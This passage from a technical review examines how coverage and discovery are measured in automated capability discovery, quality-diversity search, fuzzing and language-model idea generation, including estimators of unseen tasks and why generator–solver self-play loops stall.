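Lu and colleagues also checked whether ACD gives consistent results. They ran it three times with different random seeds, using GPT-4o in all roles, and plotted the accepted tasks on one map. The tasks from the three runs covered roughly the same regions. Lu and colleagues concluded that ACD can produce a stable "capability signature" of a model.

The agreement could equally come from a fixed tendency of the generator, since all three runs used the same model, prompt and filter. If GPT-4o tends to propose riddles, recipes and contracts regardless of what it is testing, the maps will match even if they contain no information about the solver.

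The swaps favour this second reading for the choice of topics. With Llama3-8B as the solver, GPT-4o again proposed puzzles, recipes, legal documents, poems and jokes, and Lu and colleagues note that the overall categories were similar. The topics changed when Claude was the generator, even though the solver stayed the same. The solver does affect the success rates. GPT-4o passed 70% of the tasks in its puzzle cluster, and Llama3-8B passed 28% in the corresponding one. For a fairer comparison on identical tasks, Lu and colleagues also ran Llama3-8B on all 1,330 tasks from GPT-4o's archive. It did much worse than GPT-4o on tasks with several steps of reasoning, but the gap was narrower in creative writing.

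The seeded runs also lasted only 500 rounds each, a tenth of the main run, so they show that ACD starts in the same places but not whether it would run out at the same point. Counting how many tasks from one run recur in the others would have been more informative, because these overlaps can be used to estimate how many tasks remain unseen. The Good–Turing method makes a similar estimate from the number of tasks found only once.

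### Later systems and their claims about coverage

Some later systems define what they will cover before they start testing. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) describes ACE, in which a generator divides a subject into areas and then lists the capabilities in each. For mathematics, OpenAI's o4-mini listed 78 capabilities in 10 areas and wrote 8,529 tasks to test them.

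ACE can estimate the solver's scores without testing every capability on the list. It places each capability on a map by the meaning of its description and fits a statistical model that predicts the solver's score at every point. It then tests the capability whose result should reduce the uncertainty most, updates the predictions and repeats. This works if the solver does about equally well on capabilities that are close together on the map.

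An operator of ACE can therefore say how much of the list remains untested and how uncertain the predictions are, neither of which can be learned from ACD's discovery rate. But in Afkanpour and colleagues' design the generator also writes the list, so what it can think of now limits the list rather than the search. If o4-mini overlooked a branch of mathematics, the uncertainty could fall almost to zero without any test of that branch.

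Other systems look only for failures. *ProbeLLM* (2026) starts from existing benchmarks, searches for questions that a model gets wrong and groups the failures into clusters. Models with higher error rates had more clusters (correlation 0.864). The paper takes this as a sign that the number of clusters measures the variety of a model's failures and is not an artifact of the search. However, a model that fails more often also produces more failures to cluster, and more failures usually form more clusters, as in ACD. Comparing equal numbers of failures from each model would separate the two explanations.

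*ProbeAgent* (2026) applies a similar approach to agents. It generated 347 environments, collected 1,244 failures with explanations and condensed them into 536 descriptions of how agents fail. The number of distinct groups of failures fell from 35 to 6 when GLM-5.2 replaced its predecessor, GLM-5, in the same software for running agents. The newer model may have fewer kinds of weakness, or the environments may have become too easy for it to fail often. The count also depends on how finely the system divides the failures. *ProbeAgent* also sorted 961 of the failures into eight fixed categories, such as incomplete work and violated instructions, and a new failure of a familiar type would not raise that total.

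## How coverage maps fill up in quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity search aims to collect many different solutions, each as good as possible for its kind, and records them on a map. The map shows where new items fall, while a discovery rate only measures how often a generator produces them. Most of this research concerns robots, but a task generator could keep a similar map, with subject on one axis and number of reasoning steps on the other. The filled share of the map depends heavily on how the map is drawn, so it may not be a good measure of how much is left to find.

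### One best solution per cell

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the standard algorithm, MAP-Elites. The user chooses a measure of performance and a few features of interest, then divides each feature's range into intervals to form a grid of cells. MAP-Elites starts with some random designs and puts each one into the cell that matches its features. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes a changed copy of the design there, and tests the copy. The copy takes the cell that matches its own features if that cell is empty or holds a design that performs worse. Otherwise MAP-Elites discards the copy.

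Suppose the designs are robots, performance is speed, and the features are height and weight. The table shows invented speeds for the best robot in each cell after 10, 1,000 and 100,000 attempts.

| | Light | Medium weight | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4, 5, 8 | 3, 5, 9 | empty |
| Medium height | empty, 4, 7 | 5, 7, 10 | empty, 5, 8 |
| Tall | empty, 3, 6 | empty, 6, 9 | empty, 5, 7 |

After 10 attempts, robots occupy three of the nine cells, so coverage is 33%. The next tall, light robot will enter the map however slow it is, but a robot of medium height and weight must be faster than 5 to enter. After 1,000 attempts, coverage is 89%. Coverage stays at that level because the available materials do not allow a short, heavy robot.

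The QD-score, the main measure in *Quality Diversity* (2016), combines coverage with performance:

$$\text{QD-score}=\sum_{i=1}^{t} Q_i.$$

Here $t$ is the number of cells and $Q_i$ is the best performance in cell $i$, or zero if the cell is empty. In the example, the score rises from 12 to 40 and then to 64. The last increase is 60%, although the search found no new kind of robot after the 1,000th attempt. A rising QD-score is therefore not evidence of continuing novelty unless coverage is rising too.

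### Why a full grid proves little

MAP-Elites never empties a cell, so coverage cannot fall. Because coverage also cannot exceed 100%, it must level off no matter how inventive the generator is. Growth slows long before the map is full, because more designs land in cells that are already filled. If designs land uniformly at random on a map of 100 cells, the first 100 designs fill about 63 cells, the next 100 fill about 23 more, and the next 100 fill about 9 more. Similarly, new tasks land closer and closer to a growing archive even if the generator never changes.

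Mouret and Clune point out that a cell may stay empty because no possible design belongs there or because the search failed to find one. They define coverage as a share of the cells that can be filled, which would make it 100% in the robot example, but usually nobody knows which cells those are. For a related measure, they leave out every cell that no run of any algorithm has filled. This is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but it also leaves out cells that could be filled but that every algorithm missed.

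Coverage can also miss new kinds of design, because each cell holds only one design. A robot on legs competes for the same cell as a robot on wheels if they have the same height and weight, so finding the second one does not increase coverage, even if the search had never produced legs before.

In the maze experiments in *Quality Diversity*, some runs filled every cell of the map but left many cells with low-scoring robots. Each cell stood for which of four directions a robot mostly faced in each fifth of its run, which gives $4^5=1{,}024$ cells. Each robot earned up to 1,000 points for getting close to the goal, so a perfect map would score 1,024,000. In the easiest maze, most of the 20 MAP-Elites runs scored between 950,000 and 1,000,000. Three runs also filled every cell but scored only 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000. Many of their robots had driven around inside the trap at the start of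 the maze.

Even a plateau in QD-score may come from the way the algorithm searches. In the hardest maze, algorithms that looked for new patterns of direction gained points quickly and then levelled off at a low score. Algorithms that looked for new end positions improved slowly but finished much higher, although both groups were scored on the same map of directions. Someone who had run only the direction-based algorithms would have seen a convincing plateau even though the map still had plenty of room for improvement.

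Coverage should also be compared with what random sampling achieves. Mouret and Clune tested four algorithms on a map of small neural networks, and random sampling came second on coverage, ahead of a conventional evolutionary algorithm and a more elaborate method that rewarded novelty. They call these experiments preliminary, but the result shows that random sampling can fill much of a map.

### Archives that grow or learn their own categories

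A finer grid with more features takes longer to fill, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten intervals on each of six features make a million cells. Some versions of MAP-Elites instead adjust the size of their cells as the search reaches new regions. Others drop the grid and accept any design whose distance from its nearest neighbour exceeds a threshold, much like the novelty filters that compare embeddings.

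An algorithm can also learn which features to use. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (Grillotti and Cully, 2021) describes AURORA, which records raw data from each robot, such as a camera image or the path of a puck. An encoder compresses the data into a few numbers, which serve as the features. AURORA retrains the encoder on the growing archive, for example at iterations 10, 30, 60, 100 and 150.

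Every retraining changes the distances between behaviours. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and two air-hockey shots are 0.3 apart at iteration 10. If they are 0.1 apart after retraining, the archive can keep only one of them, although neither shot has changed. AURORA recalculates the features of everything in the archive after each retraining, so the whole archive is on the same scale. But a diversity score logged at iteration 10 is still on the old scale.

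The size of the archive is no better as a record of progress, because AURORA controls it. In one version, the threshold $d_{\min}$ changes at every iteration according to

$$d_{\min}\leftarrow d_{\min}\,\bigl(1+K\,(|\mathcal{C}|-N)\bigr),$$

where $|\mathcal{C}|$ is the number of behaviours in the archive, $N$ is the target number and $K$ is a small constant. If the archive grows beyond the target, the threshold rises and AURORA removes behaviours that are now too similar. Grillotti and Cully set the target at 10,000 for two of their three tasks. An archive that levels off near 10,000 has reached its setting, whether or not new behaviours remain.

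*Vector Quantized-Elites* (Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis, 2025) uses a neural network to learn the grid. The network assigns each behaviour to the nearest entry in a learned codebook, and each entry is a cell. This removes the need to choose features by hand, but the codebook has a fixed number of entries, so coverage still has an upper limit.

Researchers often return to a fixed map so that they can compare all the results on one scale. Grillotti and Cully place the behaviours from every algorithm on a 40 by 40 grid of final positions. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) projects archives without cells onto a common grid with randomly placed centres, and *AutoQD* (2025) scores its learned features on a hand-designed map. However, a fixed map brings back the limits of hand-chosen features. On the grid of final positions, a straight air-hockey shot and one that bounces off two walls count as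 the same behaviour if the puck stops in the same place.

Other scores don't use cells. Kent, Branke and Mouret (2022) proposed a continuous version of the QD-score, and *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) developed another. In the 2025 version, each solution acts like a lamp whose brightness depends on its quality, and the score is the total light over the space of behaviours. This score doesn't depend on cell boundaries, but it does depend on the chosen features and on how far each lamp shines. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) reports coverage of 512 or 1,024 cells alongside the Vendi score, which needs no cells.

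A score that doesn't use cells can still change scale. One score in *AutoQD* multiplies the Vendi score by an algorithm's average performance, divided by the best average among the compared algorithms. Adding an algorithm with a higher average would therefore lower the scores of the others. An operator tracking one run over time should save the raw tasks or behaviours at regular intervals and rescore all the saved archives with one encoder and one set of constants.

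### Four methods in a pursuit game

*Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) used a language model to judge novelty during the search and drew a common coverage map afterwards. GPT-4o wrote programs, called policies, for a game in which a pursuer tries to catch an evader within 1,000 time steps. The pursuer is faster but cannot turn sharply. Each new policy played against the other side's policies. The four methods tested differed in what they prompted GPT-4o to write and in which policies they kept.

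| Method | Request to GPT-4o | Policies kept |
|---|---|---|
| Quality-Diversity Self-Play | Something different from the policies shown | New kinds, and better versions of old kinds |
| Novelty-Search Self-Play | Something different from the policies shown | New kinds, however weak |
| Vanilla Foundation-Model Self-Play | An improvement, given the latest score | One current policy per side |
| Open loop | A new policy, without any score | One current policy per side |

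In Quality-Diversity Self-Play, GPT-4o compares each candidate policy with its nearest neighbours in the archive. If the candidate is not novel, it competes with its nearest neighbour and replaces that neighbour if it performs better. MAP-Elites uses the same replacement rule, but with a grid.

Each method produced 250 policies per side in each of three runs. Dharna and colleagues converted each policy's code into a 64-number embedding. They used principal component analysis to find the two directions in which the pooled embeddings varied most, and divided the plane formed by those directions into a 25-by-25 grid. In each cell, they kept the policy that did best against a shared set of opponents.

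The map has 625 cells, so 250 policies could fill at most 40% of it. Policies placed uniformly at random would fill only about 206 cells, or 33%, because some would share a cell. The map would have stayed mostly empty even if every policy had been a new idea. Dharna and colleagues define the QD-score as the average win rate over all 625 cells, counting empty ones as zero, so even a method whose policies never lost could score at most 0.40.

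Two axes also leave out much of what the embeddings contain. Policies that differ only in the other 62 directions fall into the same cell. If three policies had coordinates (0.2, 0.5, 0.1), (0.2, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), a map of the first two numbers would show them as a single point. The axes also depend on which policies went into the analysis, so adding a fifth method could move the old policies into different cells. Because the embeddings describe code, two programs that steer the same way can land far apart if their authors would have described them differently.

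Despite these limits, the methods can still be usefully compared because all four had the same budget and the same map. Quality-Diversity Self-Play and Novelty-Search Self-Play covered more cells than the other two, for pursuers (p = 0.0042) and for evaders (p = 0.0067). The tests showed no clear difference in coverage between Quality-Diversity Self-Play and Novelty-Search Self-Play. Quality-Diversity Self-Play had the highest average QD-score for both pursuers and evaders, but its lead was statistically significant only for evaders (p = 0.0195). Novelty-Search Self-Play explored widely but kept many weak policies. We cannot tell from these totals whether any method was close to running out of strategies.

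A baseline without a language model gives better evidence about a generator's reach. It changed the starting programs at random, using edits that the researchers had designed for this game. Its policies occupied one cell for pursuers and one for evaders after 250 iterations, and four for pursuers and two for evaders after 100,000. GPT-4o's policies spread much further across the same map, so the baseline had not exhausted the possible programs, most of which it could not reach by small edits. The map may understate how varied the baseline's policies were, because changing one number in a program can alter its behaviour a lot while barely moving the embedding.

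Dharna and colleagues also ran the four methods on a security-themed game with seven preset levels. The methods kept producing varied attempts, but none solved the hardest level. This is what we would expect if the model had reached the limit of its capability, but it could also reflect a limit of the search. Dharna and colleagues explain that success required combining several partial solutions, which would all have had to appear in the same prompt. Giving the model those partial solutions together would help show which explanation is right.

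### Distance from the starting point

A search can also be tracked without a map, by measuring how far it has moved from its starting point. *Cultural Alien Sampler* (Artiles, Yakura and colleagues, 2025) does this with an AI system that makes pictures. In each generation, the system adds a concept to its pool, and GPT-4o combines concepts from the pool into a prompt for an image model. The paper compares four ways of choosing the new concept. Its own method, CAS, favors concepts that fit together in artworks but rarely appear together in one artist's work. The other three are choosing at random, having GPT-4o choose from a list of 3,500 concepts, and letting GPT-4o choose freely.

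They embedded every prompt and measured its distance $r_t$ from the first one. A run's saturation point is the first generation in which

$$r_t\ge 0.95\,\max_{s} r_s,$$

where the maximum covers the whole run. Each method ran for 200 generations from five different pairs of starting concepts.

| Method | Saturation point | Greatest distance | Return rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 130 | 1.25 | 0.48 |
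| CAS | 100 | 1.33 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o, from the list | 40 | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o, free choice | 25 | not stated | 0.95 |

The return rate is the share of generations that land within the method's median step length of an earlier generation. The previous generation counts, so even a path that led straight outwards would have a return rate of about one half. CAS and random choice therefore have about the lowest return rates possible.

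Random choice saturated last, but it did not travel as far as CAS or GPT-4o with the list. Human raters also found its pictures less original than those of CAS and GPT-4o, although they saw pictures from separate runs of only 10 generations. Late saturation therefore does not prove useful exploration, since it can also result from slow wandering.

The definition also gives every run a saturation point, even one that never slows down. If the distance grew by the same amount in each generation, a run of 200 generations would "saturate" at 190, and a run of 400 at 380. A search can also keep finding new subjects without getting further from the start. If the embeddings have length 1, two prompts whose embeddings are at right angles are $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ apart, not far above the distances in the table. Once a run has moved away from its first subject, it could go from ships to cathedrals to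 deserts while its distance from the start hardly changed.

The two GPT-4o versions are the most useful comparison for diagnosing a plateau. With a free choice of concepts, GPT-4o had a larger space to explore than with the list, yet it saturated earlier and repeated itself more often. It also repeated more concepts across runs with different starting points (74% compared with 59%). The likelier cause is GPT-4o's tendency to reuse a few themes, such as bioluminescence and cyberpunk, since a shortage of possible concepts cannot explain these results.

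## Estimating how many tasks have not been seen

A coverage map shows what fraction of its cells are filled, but someone has to choose the cells first and guess which ones can be filled. Ecologists can estimate how many species they have missed without such a map, using how often they caught each species they have recorded. If they trap insects in a forest for a month and catch nearly every recorded species dozens of times, few can be left, but if half of the recorded species turned up only once, many more probably remain.

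The same reasoning works for a task generator, as long as the operator has recorded the repeats. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 proposals, and the operator sorts them into 300 distinct tasks. Of these, 120 appear once and 60 appear twice. The other 120 tasks account for the remaining 760 proposals.

### The chance that the next proposal is new

The Good–Turing estimator goes back to Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, and The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* introduces it with the story of the Enigma machine. Take any of the 1,000 proposals and imagine that it came last. It would have been new only if no other proposal contained the same task, so its task must appear exactly once in the record. That is true of 120 proposals. With $f_1$ for the number of tasks seen once and $n$ for the number of proposals, the chance that the next proposal is new is about

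$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n}=\frac{120}{1000}=12\%.$$

The standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. An operator could instead count the new tasks among the last 100 proposals, but the standard error would then be about 3 points. The average over the whole run, 300 new tasks in 1,000 proposals, is much too high because almost every proposal was new at the start.

Good–Turing estimates that unseen tasks make up about 12% of the generator's output, but it does not estimate how many there are. That 12% could consist of a hundred tasks or many thousands.

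### A minimum for the total

Chao1, named after the statistician Anne Chao, estimates the number of missing tasks from the tasks seen once and twice. Suppose there are $S$ rare tasks, all equally likely, and each turns up $\lambda$ times on average in 1,000 proposals. Then about $Se^{-\lambda}$ of them never appear, $S\lambda e^{-\lambda}$ appear once, and $S\tfrac{\lambda^2}{2}e^{-\lambda}$ appear twice. Squaring the second number and dividing by twice the third gives the first. So if $f_0$ is the number of tasks never seen and $f_2$ the number seen twice,

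$$f_0\approx\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}=\frac{120^2}{2\times 60}=120,$$

and the total is about $300+120=420$. (The full formula multiplies the added term by $(n-1)/n$, which changes almost nothing here.)

If some rare tasks are rarer than others, more tasks are missing than Chao1 estimates. Chao1 is therefore a lower bound, apart from sampling error, and the result in the example means "at least about 420". The true number can be far higher. The table compares two invented generators that would produce nearly the same record after 1,000 proposals. Generator A has 94 common tasks and 326 that each turn up about once in 1,000 proposals. Generator B has 270 fairly common tasks and 6,000 that each turn up once in 100,000.

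| Expected result | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct tasks in the first 1,000 proposals | 300 | 300 |
| Tasks seen once | 120 | 120 |
| Tasks seen twice | 62 | 60 |
| Chance that the next proposal is new | 12% | 12% |
| New tasks in the next 1,000 proposals | 76 | 85 |
| New tasks in the next 9,000 proposals | 120 | 540 |
| All tasks the generator can produce | 420 | 6,270 |

Good–Turing is accurate for both generators, but Chao1 is accurate only for A and is too low for B by a factor of 15. A forecast based on Chao1 would be fairly good for either generator over the next 1,000 proposals, but over the next 9,000 it would miss most of the new tasks B produces. Chao and Lou Jost suggest extrapolating to no more than twice the sample size, according to *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), which brought these methods to software testing.

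### Comparing two runs

Capture–recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two samples. An ecologist catches some fish, marks them, releases them, and later counts the marked fish in a second catch. For a task generator, the two catches can be two separate runs.

Suppose each run finds 400 distinct tasks and 160 tasks appear in both. The first run therefore found 160 of the second run's 400 tasks, or 40%. If the second run is a fair sample of everything the generator can produce, the first run also found 40% of the whole, and the total is

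$$\frac{400\times400}{160}=1{,}000.$$

The two runs together found 640 tasks, so about 360 remain unseen. The same calculation would work for any two of Automated Capability Discovery's three seeded runs.

The method assumes that every task is equally likely to be generated, which is rarely true of a language model. Tasks that appear in every run increase the overlap and make the estimated total too low. Suppose 100 of the shared tasks are of this kind. Without them, each run has 300 tasks and the overlap is 60, which gives an estimate of 1,500. Adding the 100 tasks back raises it to 1,600, compared with the original estimate of 1,000.

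Other errors make the estimated total too large. If the matching rule misses a quarter of the shared tasks, the overlap falls to 120 and the estimate rises to 1,333. If the operator tells the second run to avoid the first run's tasks, the overlap is a poor measure of how many tasks exist. Two different generators can also have a small overlap because they specialise in different tasks.

### Why the archive is the wrong thing to count

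An archive that rejects repeats lists each of its tasks exactly once. If the operator in the first example applied Good–Turing to the 300 archived tasks, the estimated chance that the next proposal is new would be 100%. Chao1 would divide by zero, because no task appears twice. A standard variant for that case replaces $f_1^2/(2f_2)$ with $f_1(f_1-1)/2$ and would estimate the total at about 45,000 tasks.

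The counts must therefore come from the raw proposals. Whenever the filter rejects a repeat, the system should add one to the count of the archived task it matched. Capture–recapture needs only a list of distinct tasks from each run, so two archives are enough.

Even with raw counts, the filter's mistakes affect the estimates, because a repeat that it wrongly accepts usually looks like a task seen once. Suppose 40 of the 120 tasks seen once are disguised copies of common tasks. Correcting the record leaves 260 distinct tasks, 80 of them seen once. Good–Turing falls from 12% to 8%, and Chao1 falls from 420 to 313. The correction lowers the number of distinct tasks by 13% but cuts the estimated number of unseen tasks by more than half, from 120 to 53.

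### When earlier proposals affect later ones

Both Good–Turing and Chao1 assume that proposals are independent draws from a generator that stays the same. Open-ended systems usually break this assumption by design. Many show the generator its earlier tasks and ask for something different. In the extreme case, a generator that can produce only 300 tasks and follows this instruction perfectly would produce each task once before repeating any. After 299 proposals, Good–Turing would still estimate a 100% chance of a new task although only one was left, so the raw proposals would be as misleading as the archive.

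Training the generator between samples causes a different error. Suppose its range of tasks narrows halfway through the 1,000 proposals, and 110 of the 120 tasks seen once come from the first half. The overall estimate is still 12%. But only 10 of the last 500 proposals contain a task found nowhere else in the record, so the chance that the current generator's next proposal is new is closer to 2%.

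An operator can avoid both problems by pausing the loop, freezing the generator's weights and the archive, and drawing a few hundred proposals without adding any of them to the archive or the prompt. If the prompt normally includes random examples from the archive, each draw can still use a new random selection. These draws are independent, but they only show what the generator can produce at that moment, not what it would produce after more training or with a larger archive.

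### What software testers have learned

Software testers have used these estimators on far larger samples. A fuzzer tests a program by feeding it millions of automatically generated inputs. A long run without a crash does not prove that the program has no bugs, so whoever runs the fuzzer has to decide when to stop. Böhme treats each input as a captured animal and the path it takes through the code as its species. If the next input is very unlikely to take a new path, it is at least as unlikely to reveal a new bug, assuming the tools can recognize one.

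In his main example, Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on an image library for a week. The estimated totals in the first two rows come from applying Chao1 to his counts.

| Time | Paths found | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance that the next input finds a new path | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 4,944 | 447 | 70 | 7 in a million | 6,370 |
| 24 hours | about 5,090 | 95 | 42 | 0.8 in a million | 5,200 |
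| 7 days | 5,392 | not stated | not stated | not stated | 5,408 |

Böhme's display showed estimated coverage of 78% after 12 hours and 98% after 24, and he suggested that the tester should probably stop at 24 hours. But the fuzzer later found about 300 more paths, bringing the number found well above the 24-hour estimate of the total. Measured against the final estimate, coverage had been about 91% at 12 hours and 94% at 24. Stopping may still have been sensible because each new path already took about 15 minutes to find, but not because the search was nearly complete.

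Larger experiments showed the same weakness. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) examined week-long runs on 32 programs and saw coverage clearly level off in only one. In most of the others, each tenfold increase in running time added about the same amount of coverage. On a linear time axis, such a curve appears to flatten even though coverage is still growing.

They then tested seven estimators, including a version of Chao's, on six real programs. After a day on the video program ffmpeg, the highest estimate of the total was 17,237 blocks of code, but the fuzzer had covered 22,555 by the end of the week. On another program, jsoncpp, all seven estimates after three hours were 1,095, the number already covered, and the fuzzer later reached 1,124. Liyanage and colleagues call such low estimates "false peaks". Early estimates could also be far too high. After 15 minutes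 on the image program jasper, Chao's estimator gave 11,213, while the fuzzer had found 4,584 after a week and seemed to be nearly finished.

One possible cause is that the fuzzer changes as it runs. It keeps inputs that reach new code and builds further inputs from them, much as POET copies obstacle courses whose agents do well. To remove this effect, Liyanage and colleagues simulated independent draws using the block frequencies from the week-long runs, which also meant they knew the true total. Even then, the estimates carried almost no information about the total until the sample was about a tenth of the size needed to find everything. Very unequal probabilities are therefore enough to prevent a useful estimate, as in generator B. The estimators became accurate to within 3% near the end, when the operator has less need of them.

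The fuzzer's changes also cause errors, which researchers call adaptive bias. Ten minutes into one run, Böhme's method predicted that the fuzzer would have covered 71.7% of the code after 15 minutes, but it covered 83.3%. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the usual estimators substantially understate the chance of further discoveries. To bring the true risk below a chosen limit, a tester may need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer than those estimators suggest. A task generator could behave similarly if each solved task makes new ones possible. The discovery rate might be close to zero just before the solver learns a skill that makes a family of new tasks possible.

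Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, offer a partial correction. They divide the run into short overlapping windows, in which the fuzzer changes little, and shuffle the inputs within each window so that they resemble independent draws. They then estimate the discovery rate in each window, plot the rates against time on logarithmic axes, and extend the resulting straight line. On four of five programs, the error was at least ten times smaller than with the standard forecast, and the method performed well when forecasting up to three times the length of the run. This assumes that the same gradual change will continue, so a new prompt or a newly trained generator could make the forecast wrong.

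Any of these methods can be checked by comparing its predictions with what the generator later produces. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that testers, unlike ecologists, can measure the bias this way during the run. In the first example, Chao1 implies about 47 new tasks in the next 500 proposals. If the generator produces 100, the assumptions have failed and the estimate of 420 should be discarded.

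The Good–Turing estimate can also be too high when discoveries arrive in clumps. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give an invented example in which one of 100 test inputs enters a rarely used part of a program and reaches about a thousand new pieces of code at once. Good–Turing then gives a probability of 10.2, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Only three inputs reach any code seen just once, so a better estimate is 3%. In their tests, stopping when Good–Turing fell below a threshold wasted seven times as much time as using the corrected count. This problem does not arise if each proposal counts as one task, but it does if the operator counts the skills that tasks require, since a single task can introduce several.

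### Counting ideas from language models

Language models have produced a few large collections of ideas that allow similar estimates. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 research ideas on each of seven topics. The prompt listed the titles of all earlier ideas and told the model not to repeat them. Even so, only about 200 of each 4,000 were distinct, and the running total of distinct ideas levelled off. The paper counted an idea as a repeat if its embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to that of any earlier idea.

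Experts in the same study rated the model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers (5.6 versus 4.8 out of 10 on average). A generator can therefore produce ideas that each seem novel and still run out of new ones quickly. But the figure of 200 depends on the similarity rule. Each idea had to differ from every earlier one, including those rejected as repeats, so the rule was stricter than a filter that checks only the archive.

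Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, estimated a total instead of waiting for the curve to flatten. They asked GPT-4 for products that would sell to college students for less than $50. If a generator can produce $T$ ideas, all equally likely, the chance that $N$ draws miss a particular one is about $e^{-N/T}$. The expected number of distinct ideas is therefore

$$u=T\,(1-e^{-N/T}).$$

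Given $N$ and $u$, a computer can solve this for $T$. With a basic prompt, about 13.8% of some 1,200 ideas were repeats, and the estimate of $T$ was 3,700. A second prompt made the model list short ideas first, then make them bolder and more different, and only then write descriptions. Repeats fell to 11.7%, so about 1,060 ideas were distinct, and the estimate rose to 4,700.

A difference of about 25 repeats in 1,200 ideas added 1,000 ideas to the estimated total, and a slightly different similarity threshold could have changed the estimate by as much. Meincke and colleagues also left out the roughly 15% of runs in which the model skipped the step of making its ideas bolder, and this exclusion favours the second prompt.

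The formula assumes that all ideas are equally likely and that draws are independent, and neither assumption holds. In a mixed sample of about 1,200 ideas from many prompts, a collapsible laundry hamper and a portable smoothie maker each turned up 30 times. Such frequent repeats make the estimated total too low. The draws were not independent because the model had all its earlier ideas in its context, which probably reduced repeats and made the total too high. We do not know which error was larger. The figures are most useful for comparing prompts, as Meincke and colleagues recommend.

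The figures of 3,700 products and 200 research ideas also aren't directly comparable. Both studies set the similarity threshold at 0.8, but they used different encoders, so a similarity of 0.8 may not mean the same thing in both.

In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) took 200 product ideas from people and measured the cosine distance from each to the nearest GPT-4o idea. As the pool of GPT-4o ideas grew from 100 to 1,000, the average distance fell from 0.546 to 0.478, with no sign of levelling off. For the human idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell more slowly, from 0.762 to 0.711.

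Terwiesch and colleagues conclude that a large enough pool approaches human-level coverage, but judging by their numbers, the pool still seems far from that level. A distance of 0.478 is a similarity of 0.522, which is lower than the 0.55 between a charging wristband and a storage belt in the 2024 study, which seems to have used the same encoder. A typical human idea therefore had no real counterpart among the 1,000. The average distance would also keep falling for a while if the generator only filled in gaps between its earlier ideas, so the lack of a plateau is weak evidence that the generator was still reaching new regions.

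In the same study, separate sessions gave the independent draws that suit the estimators best, but they also made the generator's ideas much less diverse. The diversity score (one minus the average similarity) was 0.452 when GPT-4o wrote one idea in each of 100 separate sessions, and 0.679 when it wrote lists of 100 ideas and could see what it had already written. An estimate from the separate sessions would be sound for that way of prompting but too low for list prompting.

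### Why the estimates stop at the generator's reach

The estimates above leave out tasks that the generator can never propose, however many there are, because those tasks don't affect the number of tasks seen once or twice. Böhme likewise says that his statistical claims about fuzzing hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can produce from its starting files and its ways of changing them. Capture–recapture has the same limit, since two runs can't reveal a task that neither can produce.

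When Meincke and colleagues changed the prompt, the estimate of how many product ideas the generator could produce rose by 1,000. The generator's actual range may have grown too, but the set of things that could be sold to students did not. Terwiesch and colleagues found that giving GPT-4o random personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, raised its diversity score from 0.679 to 0.757, close to the human score of 0.773.

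Newer models also favour some kinds of idea over others. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the earlier work that each of 11,683 published papers had built on, and had them propose ideas of their own. Depending on the model, 47% to 64% of the ideas were attempts to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. The human ideas had all passed peer review, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the published papers show that the same earlier work could lead to many other kinds of idea, which the models proposed much less often.

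High estimates are therefore more informative than low ones. If each independent draw from the current generator still has a 12% chance of being a new task, and the filter's errors cannot explain that figure, the task space is not exhausted by that measure. If the chance falls to nearly zero, the generator has run out of tasks it produces with any regularity, but a different prompt or model may still produce thousands of new ones.

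## Why self-play loops between a generator and a solver stall

Estimates of unseen tasks describe only the generator. In self-play, the generator and the solver are language models that train on each other's output, and either can limit the other's progress. They often start as copies of the same model. The solver's scores typically rise for a few rounds, then level off or fall. A shortage of new tasks could explain why a solver stops improving, but it does not easily explain why some solvers end up worse than before training.

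### How R-Zero's questions deteriorated

R-Zero, in which the solver learns from its own majority answers, is a clear case of such a fall. Li, Huang and colleagues (*Questioning the Questions*, 2026) ran it for ten rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The model's average score over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.2 to 49.1 by round three, then fell to 34.6 by round ten.

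To find out why, they had a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, inspect 200 questions from each of the first five rounds. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% to 39.5%. The invalid ones had missing conditions, contradictory assumptions or similar flaws. R-Zero's difficulty filter lowered the share further. Only 27.6% of the questions that passed it in round five were valid, presumably because flawed questions often produce the partial disagreement that the filter selects for.

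Li and colleagues then trained the base model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions: the original, which included 507 flawed questions, and a version in which GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them. The model trained on the repaired set averaged 49.9. The one trained on the original set averaged 46.5, about the same as before training. The flawed questions therefore seem to have cancelled most of the benefit of training.

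The questions were also repetitive, with three types making up 59.5% of a sample from round five. R-Zero's repetition penalty groups questions by wording. It had split the most common type into 22 groups, so it penalized each question of that type far less than it should have.

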